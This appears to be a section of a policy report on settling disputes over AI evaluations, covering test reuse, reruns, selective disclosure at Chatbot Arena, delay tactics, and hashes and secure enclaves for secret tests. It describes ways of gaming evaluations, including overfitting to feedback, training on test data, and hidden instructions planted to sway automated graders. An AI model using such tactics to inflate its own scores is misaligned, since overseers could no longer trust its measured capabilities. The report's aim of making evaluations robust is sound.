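Pass-or-fail answers also reveal information about the test, but more slowly. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with this by dividing a fixed allowance for error among all the sequences of decisions that could occur. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate how much such feedback widens the margin of error. In their example, a developer submits up to 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. On a 5,000-item test, the guaranteed margin of error grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 points by the seventh improvement. On a 200-item test like Weir's, the same formula gives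 12 and 23.5 points. These are worst-case figures, but they mean that a small test can guarantee very little after several rounds of feedback.

People have reused many machine-learning tests for years without much harm. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, and agents that received only yes-or-no feedback did about as well as agents that saw full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the data used to check their models and told them to maximise their scores above all else, 38 of 102 results were more than 10 per cent better on that data than on fresh data. A developer that objects in good faith probably learns little it can exploit, so the main worry is a developer that sets out to learn the test.

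Detailed results make an evaluation easier to game. The Ladder works because only one model at a time can be the best, but when a test reports several criteria separately, many models can each be best in a different way. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with a program that sent each question to one of two models, at first by chance. In one version, they saw a score only when it set a new overall record. In the other, they saw the task-by-task results of any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. The final program took an undeserved first place in 95 per cent of trials with the detailed feedback, compared with about half with only overall records. The attacks took at least 2,048 submissions, far more than an appeals system would handle, and Allouah and Duchi leave open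 how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

Evaluators can limit the number of answers, but they must define whom the limit covers. ImageNet (2015), an image-recognition contest, allowed two submissions a week to its test server. Its organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. They declared the team's results not directly comparable with others and asked it to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised, but according to AIwire (2015), its leader, Ren Wu, argued that the limit applied to each person. By his count, his paper's five authors could have submitted about 260 times. Multiple accounts are a problem even for the Ladder because, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test must grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

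Weir should therefore count a company's objections together with those of its subsidiaries. Unlike baseball, Weir should also count successful objections, because a successful objection to a test item reveals as much as a failed one. Weir could also retire every item it has discussed, but it would have to write and check a replacement for each one.

### Asking for another run

When a system's true score is near 50 per cent, a 200-item test has a standard error of about 3.5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200)). Suppose the pass mark is 50 per cent and each run uses 200 fresh items of equal difficulty. A system whose true score is exactly at the pass mark has about an even chance of passing any one run. If its developer can demand three reruns and keep the best result, the system fails only if it scores below the pass mark in all four runs. The chance of that is about 1 in 16, so the system has about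 a 94 per cent chance of passing.

The evaluator can remove this advantage by pooling the four runs into a single test of 800 items, which has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

| True score | Passes one run | Passes at least one of four | Passes on the pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points above the pass mark | 84% | 99.9% | 98% |
| At the pass mark | 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 3.5 points below | 16% | 50% | 2% |
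| 7 points below | 2% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

Pooling also helps developers with a good case and hurts only those hoping to pass by luck. With pooling, a system 3.5 points above the pass mark passes 98 per cent of the time instead of 84.

Rerunning the same items adds less information than testing on new ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80 per cent of the problems. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the margin of error for new problems by only 14 per cent for the median model, and by 23 per cent at most. If Weir reran its original 200 items three times, it could still pool the results to stop Larch from choosing the best run, but it shouldn't claim the precision of an 800-item test.

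A developer can still exploit the remaining variation between runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than its worst. One agent averaged 23.9 per cent, but its developer could have reported 26.4 per cent by choosing the best run. Setting the models to their least random mode did not remove the variation.

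Larch could do better still by asking Weir to rerun only the 14 items its agent failed. If each had a one-in-three chance of passing the second time, Larch would have about a 74 per cent chance of gaining the four items it needs. A fair rerun has to cover passes as well as fails, because if none of the 186 passes are retested, the score can rise but not fall.

US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found that some drug makers used the same trick, repeating a failed laboratory test until it passed and then ignoring the failure. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) condemns this as "testing into compliance". It tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to report every result. A retest result can replace the original one only if the laboratory clearly made a mistake.

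The FDA is also wary of averaging a failed result with later ones. Suppose a drug must contain between 90 and 110 per cent of the stated dose. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which passes, although the two retests tend to confirm that the dose is low. Results of 80, 85 and 105 have the same average but vary so much that the test may be unreliable. Pooling makes more sense for AI systems, whose behaviour varies from run to run, but the FDA's examples are a good reason to publish each run beside the pooled score. The FDA's exception for laboratory mistakes also applies to AI evaluations. If Weir's database tool crashed during the first run, Weir should discard that run, because pooling it would penalise Larch for Weir's fault.

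### Publishing only the good scores

A developer that can test in private several times and publish the best result doesn't need to demand reruns. Borrowers do something similar when they shop for a credit rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated this kind of private testing at Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public ranking of AI models. Visitors type a request, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores.

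Arena let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, see how they scored and withdraw them. Between January and March 2025, researchers counted 27 such models from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Because each score is partly luck, the highest of 27 will usually overstate its model's ability, even if the models are all equally good.

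To measure the effect, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of a model called Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but the paper gives conflicting figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

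Arena replied that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much models vary. It estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped. Its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it said any developer could enter several versions if Arena had room.

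Arena was right about the simulation, but the point about noise supports its critics, because a developer that picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise. The two copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are 95 per cent margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is much less than 100 points, but more than the gap between the two copies, and four other models scored within that gap. New votes eventually correct the score, but by then the developer has already announced its launch-day ranking.

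Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The researchers entered their test models through Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking, and Arena was defending its product. Nobody ruled on the dispute, but it led to changes. The original abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* claimed that training on Arena's data could improve a model's performance by up to 112 per cent "on the arena distribution". Arena objected that the researchers had measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automated grader. The abstract of the later conference version names ArenaHard.

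Arena changed its rules too. In its 2025 reply, it said it planned to mark a new model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every model tested anonymously before release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the result. If a developer releases a different model from the one it tested early, Arena removes the score until it can test the released one. But developers can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and the rules don't require anyone to publish how many they tried.

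That matters more as the ranking's influence grows. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026) reports that developers are among the service's intended customers and that Arena now also ranks models on alignment, such as whether they falsely claim to have finished a task.

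A developer that can withdraw from an evaluation after seeing a draft can disclose results selectively by contesting every bad draft, withdrawing if it loses, and publishing the good ones. METR's pilot with four companies let them withdraw without any public record. An evaluator can prevent this by registering each test publicly before it starts and reporting how it ended. However, developers may then be slower to bring in outsiders while a model is unfinished, which is when criticism is most useful. For early tests, publishing only the number of versions tested would be a reasonable compromise. Readers could then discount a score that was, for example, the best of 27, and the developer could keep the other 26 scores private.

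### Playing for time

If an open dispute suspends an adverse verdict, a developer can gain from a dispute it is certain to lose. Suppose the "Fail" label costs Larch £5,000 a week in sales. A hopeless objection that suspends the label for 12 weeks would save Larch £60,000, so a £10,000 appeal fee wouldn't deter it. If Weir decided within two weeks, the objection would save Larch at most £10,000.

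Mine operators in the United States could once delay tougher enforcement by contesting violations. A 1977 law lets the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) take tougher action, including closure orders, against mines with a pattern of serious violations. Under MSHA's earlier rules, a violation didn't count towards a pattern while the operator was still contesting it, because only final violations counted. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears these contests, cites an official report that MSHA had issued just one pattern notice in 32 years. MSHA never enforced the notice, because the Commission changed some of the findings behind it. No mine was on pattern status until 2011, according to ISHN's *MSHA to publish pattern of violations final rule*.

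MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013) let the agency also count violations still under dispute. In the Department of Labor's announcement, the agency's head complained of waiting months or years for the outcome of citations that an operator "can easily contest". The new rules also removed a second obstacle, the warning MSHA had to send before it could issue a notice.

The mining industry's serious objection was that many of the citations were wrong. The law firm Dinsmore (2017), summarising the industry's case, reports that operators contested 70 per cent of serious citations in 2011 and that 33 per cent were cancelled, dismissed or modified. Coal Age puts the share of serious allegations dismissed after a contest at about 30 per cent. An agency that acts before such disputes end will sometimes punish a mine over a finding that is later overturned.

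Delay is even more tempting for AI developers, because a model may be obsolete within months. The dispute between curl and the researcher took 134 days, so a developer that released a new model every three months could replace the disputed one before a dispute that long ended. Delay is most dangerous before release. If Alder's model fails a safety test and an objection suspends the result, Alder could publish the model's weights, and no later ruling could recall them.

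The best defence is to keep a fail in force while it is disputed, mark it as contested and decide the dispute quickly. Developers that deserved to pass still have to wait for a correction, so the evaluator needs a deadline as well. For a product already on sale, a panel could suspend the verdict if a first look at the evidence suggests it is probably wrong. The panel should be much more reluctant to suspend a verdict when that would allow an irreversible release.

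### Wearing the evaluator down

A developer can also pressure an evaluator to soften a verdict by making it slow or expensive to defend. Suppose Alder's model fails 1,000 items of a 5,000-item test, and Alder has a language model write an objection to each one. If an evaluator needs 20 minutes to check an objection, checking them all would take one person more than eight working weeks. The evaluator might instead change "high risk" to "moderate risk" to end the dispute. A lawsuit can have the same effect even if the developer loses the first ruling, as CrowdStrike did against NSS Labs, because the evaluator has to pay its lawyers either way.

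The best evidence again comes from mining. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm sympathetic to mine operators, reported around the time of the 2013 rule that operators had 59,000 contested violations outstanding. It said this backlog was part of the reason MSHA stopped waiting for final decisions. The firm also complained that MSHA resisted changing a citation until a case was close to trial, so contests were slow and expensive for operators too.

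An agency with 59,000 open cases has a reason to soften charges to clear its backlog, so some of the citations that MSHA dropped or modified in 2011 may have been correct. Others were surely mistakes, but the totals don't distinguish between the two. An AI evaluator's overturn rate would have the same weakness if it counted verdicts the evaluator softened under pressure.

An evaluator can handle a large number of objections by checking a sample. Suppose Alder disputes all 1,000 of its failed items and needs 200 of them re-marked to reach the pass mark. If the evaluator checks 50 objections at random and finds none valid, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 60 of the 1,000 are valid, so it can uphold the fail without reading the rest. A few grades may still be wrong, and the evaluator should correct those if Alder can identify its strongest objections. Sampling doesn't help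 against lawsuits. For those, a small evaluator needs insurance, a legal defence fund or a contract that sends disputes to a panel first.

### Whom each filter shuts out

| Filter | What it mainly prevents | Who loses a fair hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Weak objections with little at stake | Small developers |
| Cap on objections | Learning the test; floods | Developers facing a test with many separate faults |
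| Deadline | Delay | Developers with few staff, or with late access to the logs |
| Duty to bring new evidence | Repeated arguments and speculative reruns | Developers that accept the facts but dispute the reasoning, or can't see the test |
| Penalty for bad faith | Invented claims; hidden accounts | Cautious developers with honest but uncertain claims |

Fees are the weakest of these filters against gaming, since they don't deter rich developers. Caps work better, but a strict cap would have been unfair to a developer whose model was tested on the dozens of faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator can allow for such cases by counting all objections with the same cause as a single objection. A developer could then submit "the tests require names that the task never mentions" as one objection, with a list of examples.

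Requiring new evidence is sensible for a second dispute over the same verdict, but harsh for a first one. Larch may have only Weir's own transcripts, which may be enough to show that the grader misread them. If Larch requests a rerun, Weir could ask it to name a specific fault that the rerun would reveal.

The Baidu case shows that penalties need clear rules. Using 30 accounts looks like an attempt to avoid a limit, but the team's leader could point to wording that didn't mention teams. An evaluator should punish only conduct it can prove, such as forging logs or secretly altering a model, and never punish a developer merely for losing a dispute. If losing were punished, a developer with a 60 per cent chance of being right might not report a real fault in the test.

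### Evaluators that publish first

Developers can fairly reply that evaluators game the process too. An evaluator can get attention by publishing a striking result just before a conference or product launch, and few people will notice a correction a month later. It can also use the filters to its own advantage. Weir could set a ten-day deadline and release its logs on the ninth day, or demand new evidence while keeping all the evidence to itself. It could also follow the Ladder's approach and reply only that "the verdict stands", which could hide that three of Larch's four complaints were correct.

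Arena was in the developer's position when researchers evaluated its ranking. It complained that they had left out the margins of error it had given them for the scores of the identical copies. The paper now prints the margins beside the scores, and a short check before publication could have settled that point.

The rules should therefore bind both sides. The deadline for objecting should start only when the developer has the records it needs, and the evaluator should have a deadline for answering. An evaluator that publishes without notice should waive its fee and correct proven mistakes as prominently as it announced the verdict. However, notice also gives a developer time to call its lawyers, and users may need an urgent warning about a dangerous product already on sale. A few working days to check facts would usually be enough, and in an emergency the evaluator could publish at once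 and hear the developer's objections immediately afterwards.

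## How can a dispute be settled when both the test and the model are secret?

Suppose an evaluator called Tarn tests whether the newest model from Alder, a developer, could help someone make a biological weapon. Tarn asks 200 secret questions, and an automated grader marks 132 of the answers correct. This score of 66 per cent is above the 60 per cent threshold at which Alder has promised to delay release, so Tarn reports a dangerous capability. Alder thinks the questions were too easy and the grading too lenient, but it can't show either without reading the questions and the graded answers.

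The evaluator, Tarn, can't safely give its test questions to the developer, Alder, because Alder could train its next model on them and ruin the test. Tarn can't publish them in its own defence for the same reason. Alder also suspects that Tarn tested the wrong version of the model, but proving which version ran might mean opening files that Alder regards as trade secrets. Alder's contract with Tarn may also stop Tarn from publishing what it learns.

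Until recently, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator had to give the developer its questions or the developer had to give the evaluator its model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

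### How missing evidence decides court cases

Courts already face this problem when someone sues over an AI system. Cen, Ismael and Zheng found in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that such cases often end in dismissal or settlement before a court considers who is right. The person suing must show why they need the company's evidence, but often can't do so without already having it. The researchers did not count how often this happens, but the selected cases they studied show clearly how it works.

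Two of them concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly DNA evidence points to a suspect. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to let the defence examine its source code, partly because published studies already described and tested the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court allowed an examination, noting that the program's creator had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The defence could also point to a similar program whose code left out some of the DNA data. The documentation did not disclose this choice, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Similarly, a description of Tarn's method would not reveal that its grader had misread 20 answers.

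Partial access can fail too. When *The New York Times* and other newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI gave them two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After the newspapers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results stored on one of the machines were deleted. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the machine. Whoever was at fault, a reviewer should not have to keep its only copy of the evidence on the other side's computers.

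Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for requests like Alder's. A court would ask whether Alder could prove its case without more access, and whether it could do so with everything Tarn has. If more access would make the difference, the court would weigh its value to Alder against the risk to Tarn. Tarn could then offer a safer substitute, such as a representative sample or supervised testing. Their test measures risk as the money the evidence holder might lose, which would badly understate the danger of leaking a question about biological weapons. Allowing a substitute is useful, though, because Alder doesn't need to see Tarn's whole evaluation if something less would prove its point.

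### A sample for the developer, or everything for an expert

The simplest substitute is for Tarn to show Alder a random sample of questions, with the answers and grades, and never use them again. Neither side should choose the sample. If Tarn releases 20 of its 200 questions and Alder proves that four are faulty, the best estimate is that a fifth of the test is faulty, but the true share could be from about 6 to 44 per cent. A sample can therefore reveal a problem without establishing the correct score. Tarn also loses a tenth of its test, and some of these questions may be too dangerous to release.

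Tarn could instead give the full record to a neutral expert, who reports only conclusions. The expert can find any error in the record, and Alder learns little about the test. However, both sides must trust the expert, and Alder's engineers can't point out a fault in a transcript they haven't seen. They can partly make up for this by giving the expert a written list of things to check, such as whether the grader counted an answer as correct when the model had only repeated the question.

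### New questions of the same difficulty

A retest on new questions can show whether the result depended on the questions Tarn asked. The new set has to be as hard as the old one, which is difficult to arrange after a dispute has begun. Tarn can solve this by writing 400 questions at the start and reserving a random half. Any difference in difficulty between the halves is then due to chance. With 200 questions in each half, though, the same model's two scores could easily differ by up to ten points.

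Alder must settle on the exact model before it sees any questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who knows the test data can produce a model that scores over 99 per cent on it and under 30 per cent on new data of the same kind. A retest can't reveal a fault in the test's design. If Tarn's questions measure textbook knowledge instead of weapons skills, its reserve questions will too.

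### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets Tarn prove later that it did not change its questions or marking guide after seeing the results. Tarn runs the file through a program that produces a short string of characters, called a hash, and publishes it. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file, or make another file with the same hash. If Tarn later shows the marking guide to an expert, the expert can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

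Anthropic has used this method for security flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) could not describe most of the flaws the model had found, because over 99 per cent of them were still unpatched. They published hashes of some of the reports and promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people affected.

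A hash can reveal a short secret. If Tarn committed to the word "fail", anyone could compute the hashes of "pass" and "fail" and see which matched. Tarn can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. Tarn could cheat by committing to ten marking guides and later revealing only the most convenient, so a neutral registrar should accept just one per test.

Alder can commit to its model in the same way. The hash identifies the file that contains the model's weights, but it doesn't prove that this file produced a particular answer. To prove that, the two sides need a trustworthy record of what the computer ran.

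### Attested hardware

Some chips can keep such a record. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements that anyone can check against the manufacturer's published certificates. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a secure enclave, and encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. It also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave, which produces a statement called an attestation. Tarn and Alder can check that the hash matches the software they agreed on, and then one sends in its questions and the other its model.

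In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that signs a single record containing the test result and hashes of the model, test code and test data. They ran it on a small, compressed Llama model, using ordinary processors with a secure enclave. They report that running it this way cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip, but their own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, make it about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches their price for ordinary processors without the enclave.

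Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own, which slow the work by less than 5 per cent. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' chatbot safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Google could not see the prompts, and the outside evaluator, the research institute AVERI, could not see the model's weights.

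This was an advance, but AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them, and here the cloud company was also the developer under test. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and some of Google's code stayed hidden from AVERI, which accepted this. In a dispute, a third company should host the test. The pilot also used a small model on one chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together.

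The computation is now the quick part of the process. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues that used a small public model and five rows of data. The whole process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

Enclaves can also make appeals harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes evaluations in which each side would learn only the final result. That protects both sides' secrets, but if the enclave then erases everything else, nobody can check whether the grader misread an answer. If a developer may appeal the result, the enclave should therefore save encrypted transcripts before it shuts down, and a neutral party should hold the key.

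### A design for grant applications

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed a system for a similar conflict. A public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. It keeps the marking guide secret so that applicants can't write to please the model, but a rejected applicant should still be able to appeal to an independent board. The system would work as follows:

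1. The agency computes a hash of the applicant's original file. It removes invisible text and other places where an applicant could hide instructions to the model, records anything suspicious, and computes a hash of the cleaned version.
2. A chip with an enclave signs a hash of the model, marking guide and prompt. An outside verifier compares it with a list of approved hashes that the agency published when it adopted its policy.
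3. The model scores the proposal inside the enclave and writes its reasons.
4. The enclave signs a bundle containing the hashes, the time, the scores and the reasons.
5. The agency stores the bundle in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and a human panel decides whether to fund the proposal.

The appeal board can use the bundle to check whether the agency scored the right file, used the approved guide and didn't change the score afterwards. It can't tell from the bundle whether the proposal deserved its score, because the approved guide could itself be unfair, for example by favouring long proposals. Bicakci would also prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved hashes, warning that an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper reports no trial of the system.

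The design would need several changes if the party being judged were an AI developer. An applicant gives its proposal to the agency, but Alder wouldn't give Tarn its weights, so the enclave would have to keep each side's files secret from the other. Both sides would also have to approve the software, including any code Alder wants to hide. Trask and colleagues suggest restricting hidden code to a list of operations that can't send data out of the enclave, although they couldn't fully do this with Gemini.

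Unlike a proposal, which doesn't change between readings, a model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Tarn would need a signed record of every run, and the board would have to compare success rates instead of expecting identical answers. Finally, hidden instructions could now appear in the model's answers, where a sentence might sway the automated grader. Tarn should keep both the original answer and any cleaned version it gives the grader, because the dispute could be about the part it removed.

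### What the evaluator must keep

All of these methods depend on records that Tarn makes during the test.

| Record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model's weights | Whether Tarn tested the right version |
| Standing instructions, tools, filters and other settings | Whether the test conditions were as agreed |
| Test plan and pass mark, with the date | Whether Tarn changed the rules after seeing results |
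| Every question, and when Tarn used it | Whether a question was faulty or had leaked |
| Full transcripts, including crashed and repeated runs | What the model did, and whether Tarn left anything out |
| The grader's version, prompt and marking guide | Whether the grading followed the plan |
| The reason for each grade, and any human correction | Whether the grader misread an answer |

Tarn should keep these records until the deadline for disputes has passed and any open dispute has ended. In a Canadian visa case that Cen and colleagues describe, the immigration service deleted its officers' working spreadsheets every day, so the applicant could not examine them. The evaluator's records matter even more when the developer has none, for example because the European Commission made it switch off logging during a test.

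### Alder's dispute, from finding to ruling

Suppose Tarn and Alder had prepared for a dispute. Tarn wrote 400 questions and kept a random half in reserve. It registered hashes of the questions, the marking guide and a plan. Under the plan, every question had to require knowledge beyond an undergraduate textbook. If a corrected score fell within five points of the pass mark, either side could demand a retest, and the combined score would decide the result. Alder registered a hash of its model and kept an exact copy. A third company hosted the test in an enclave, which saved encrypted transcripts.

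Tarn sends Alder the finding in private, and Alder holds back the release while it objects. Alder's complaint that the wrong version was tested takes minutes to resolve, because the registrar only has to compare the hash in the attestation with the one Alder registered, and they match.

Two biologists whom both sides accept then read the 200 questions in a secure room, without seeing the model's answers. They decide that 30 questions need only textbook knowledge and remove them under Tarn's own plan. The automated grader had marked 23 of those 30 answers correct, so the score falls to 109 out of 170, or 64 per cent. The biologists then grade the remaining 170 answers without seeing the automated grades. They judge only 100 correct, or 59 per cent, which is below the 60 per cent mark.

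Alder was partly right about both the questions and the grading, and its model would be cleared if the procedure stopped here. But a score based on 170 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, so Tarn asks for the retest. The biologists first remove 25 of the reserve questions for the same reason as before. Alder's saved model then answers the other 175 in the enclave, and the biologists accept 114 answers, or 65 per cent. The combined score is 214 out of 345, or 62 per cent, with a margin of error of about five points.

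The biologists rule that the finding stands. Tarn must lower the published score from 66 to 62 per cent, state the margin of error and disclose how many questions the biologists struck out. It can also show Alder the rejected questions, because textbook questions are no longer useful to Tarn and reveal nothing dangerous. Alder gets the biologists' general reasons for the rest. Alder can still argue in public that a model could answer 60 per cent of such questions without helping an attacker much, since neither the pass mark nor the reasoning behind it needs to be secret.

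This procedure uses up Tarn's reserve and takes days of expert time, which is reasonable when the finding could delay the release of a major model. Larch's dispute over its email agent would need far less, since one neutral person could read the four disputed items and their transcripts in an afternoon.

### If the model has changed

Alder may have updated or withdrawn the model before the dispute ends. If it kept a copy, anyone with access can compute a hash of the copy's weights and confirm that it is the version Tarn tested. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator could prove in court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had passed an audit. But if Alder's product also relied on a search engine or another company's database, nobody may be able to recreate the original conditions, even with the same weights.

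If no copy of the model survives, the expert has to decide from the transcripts, which can show a grading error but not how the model would have answered better questions. The ruling should then depend partly on who lost the evidence. Courts sometimes draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the side that destroyed or withheld it. If Alder deleted the model after learning of the dispute, the finding should stand. If Tarn lost the transcripts, it should withdraw any grade it can no longer support. Accidental loss deserves more leniency, but a developer that agrees to a test should have to keep the tested version for a fixed period, perhaps six months.

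If Alder has released a new version, that version needs its own test, and the old verdict should remain on record under the old version's name.

### If the finding is too dangerous to share

Some evidence could cause harm if even a few more people saw it. Google faced this problem in March 2026, when its researchers found that a smaller quantum computer than expected could break the cryptography protecting many cryptocurrencies. According to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, the company kept the designs secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that a claim is true without learning the secret behind it.

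The proof's reliability depended on the software that produced it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company used bugs in Google's code to create a proof of a better result than Google's without having found one. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Google's designs also didn't stay secret for long. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that others had recreated and improved on them within about two months.

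Zero-knowledge proofs would help Tarn little. They suit claims that a computer can check, such as whether a circuit gives the right output, but no program can reliably check whether a set of instructions would produce a dangerous virus. Bicakci adds that the proofs are still far too slow for routine use with large language models.

Tarn therefore has to rely on a few people with security clearance, who read the evidence on a computer with no internet connection. One or two named specialists from Alder could join them. Showing these specialists the model's answers adds little risk, because Alder already has the model, and they may notice mistakes that the neutral biologists miss. Tarn should still hide its unused questions from them. The public would see the verdict, a hash of the full report, and the reviewers' names if it is safe to publish them. Anthropic could promise to reveal its security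 reports within months because software makers can fix the flaws. No similar fix can protect people from a new virus, so Tarn may never be able to publish its report. In that case, the hash would only let a later reviewer with clearance confirm that nobody had altered the report.
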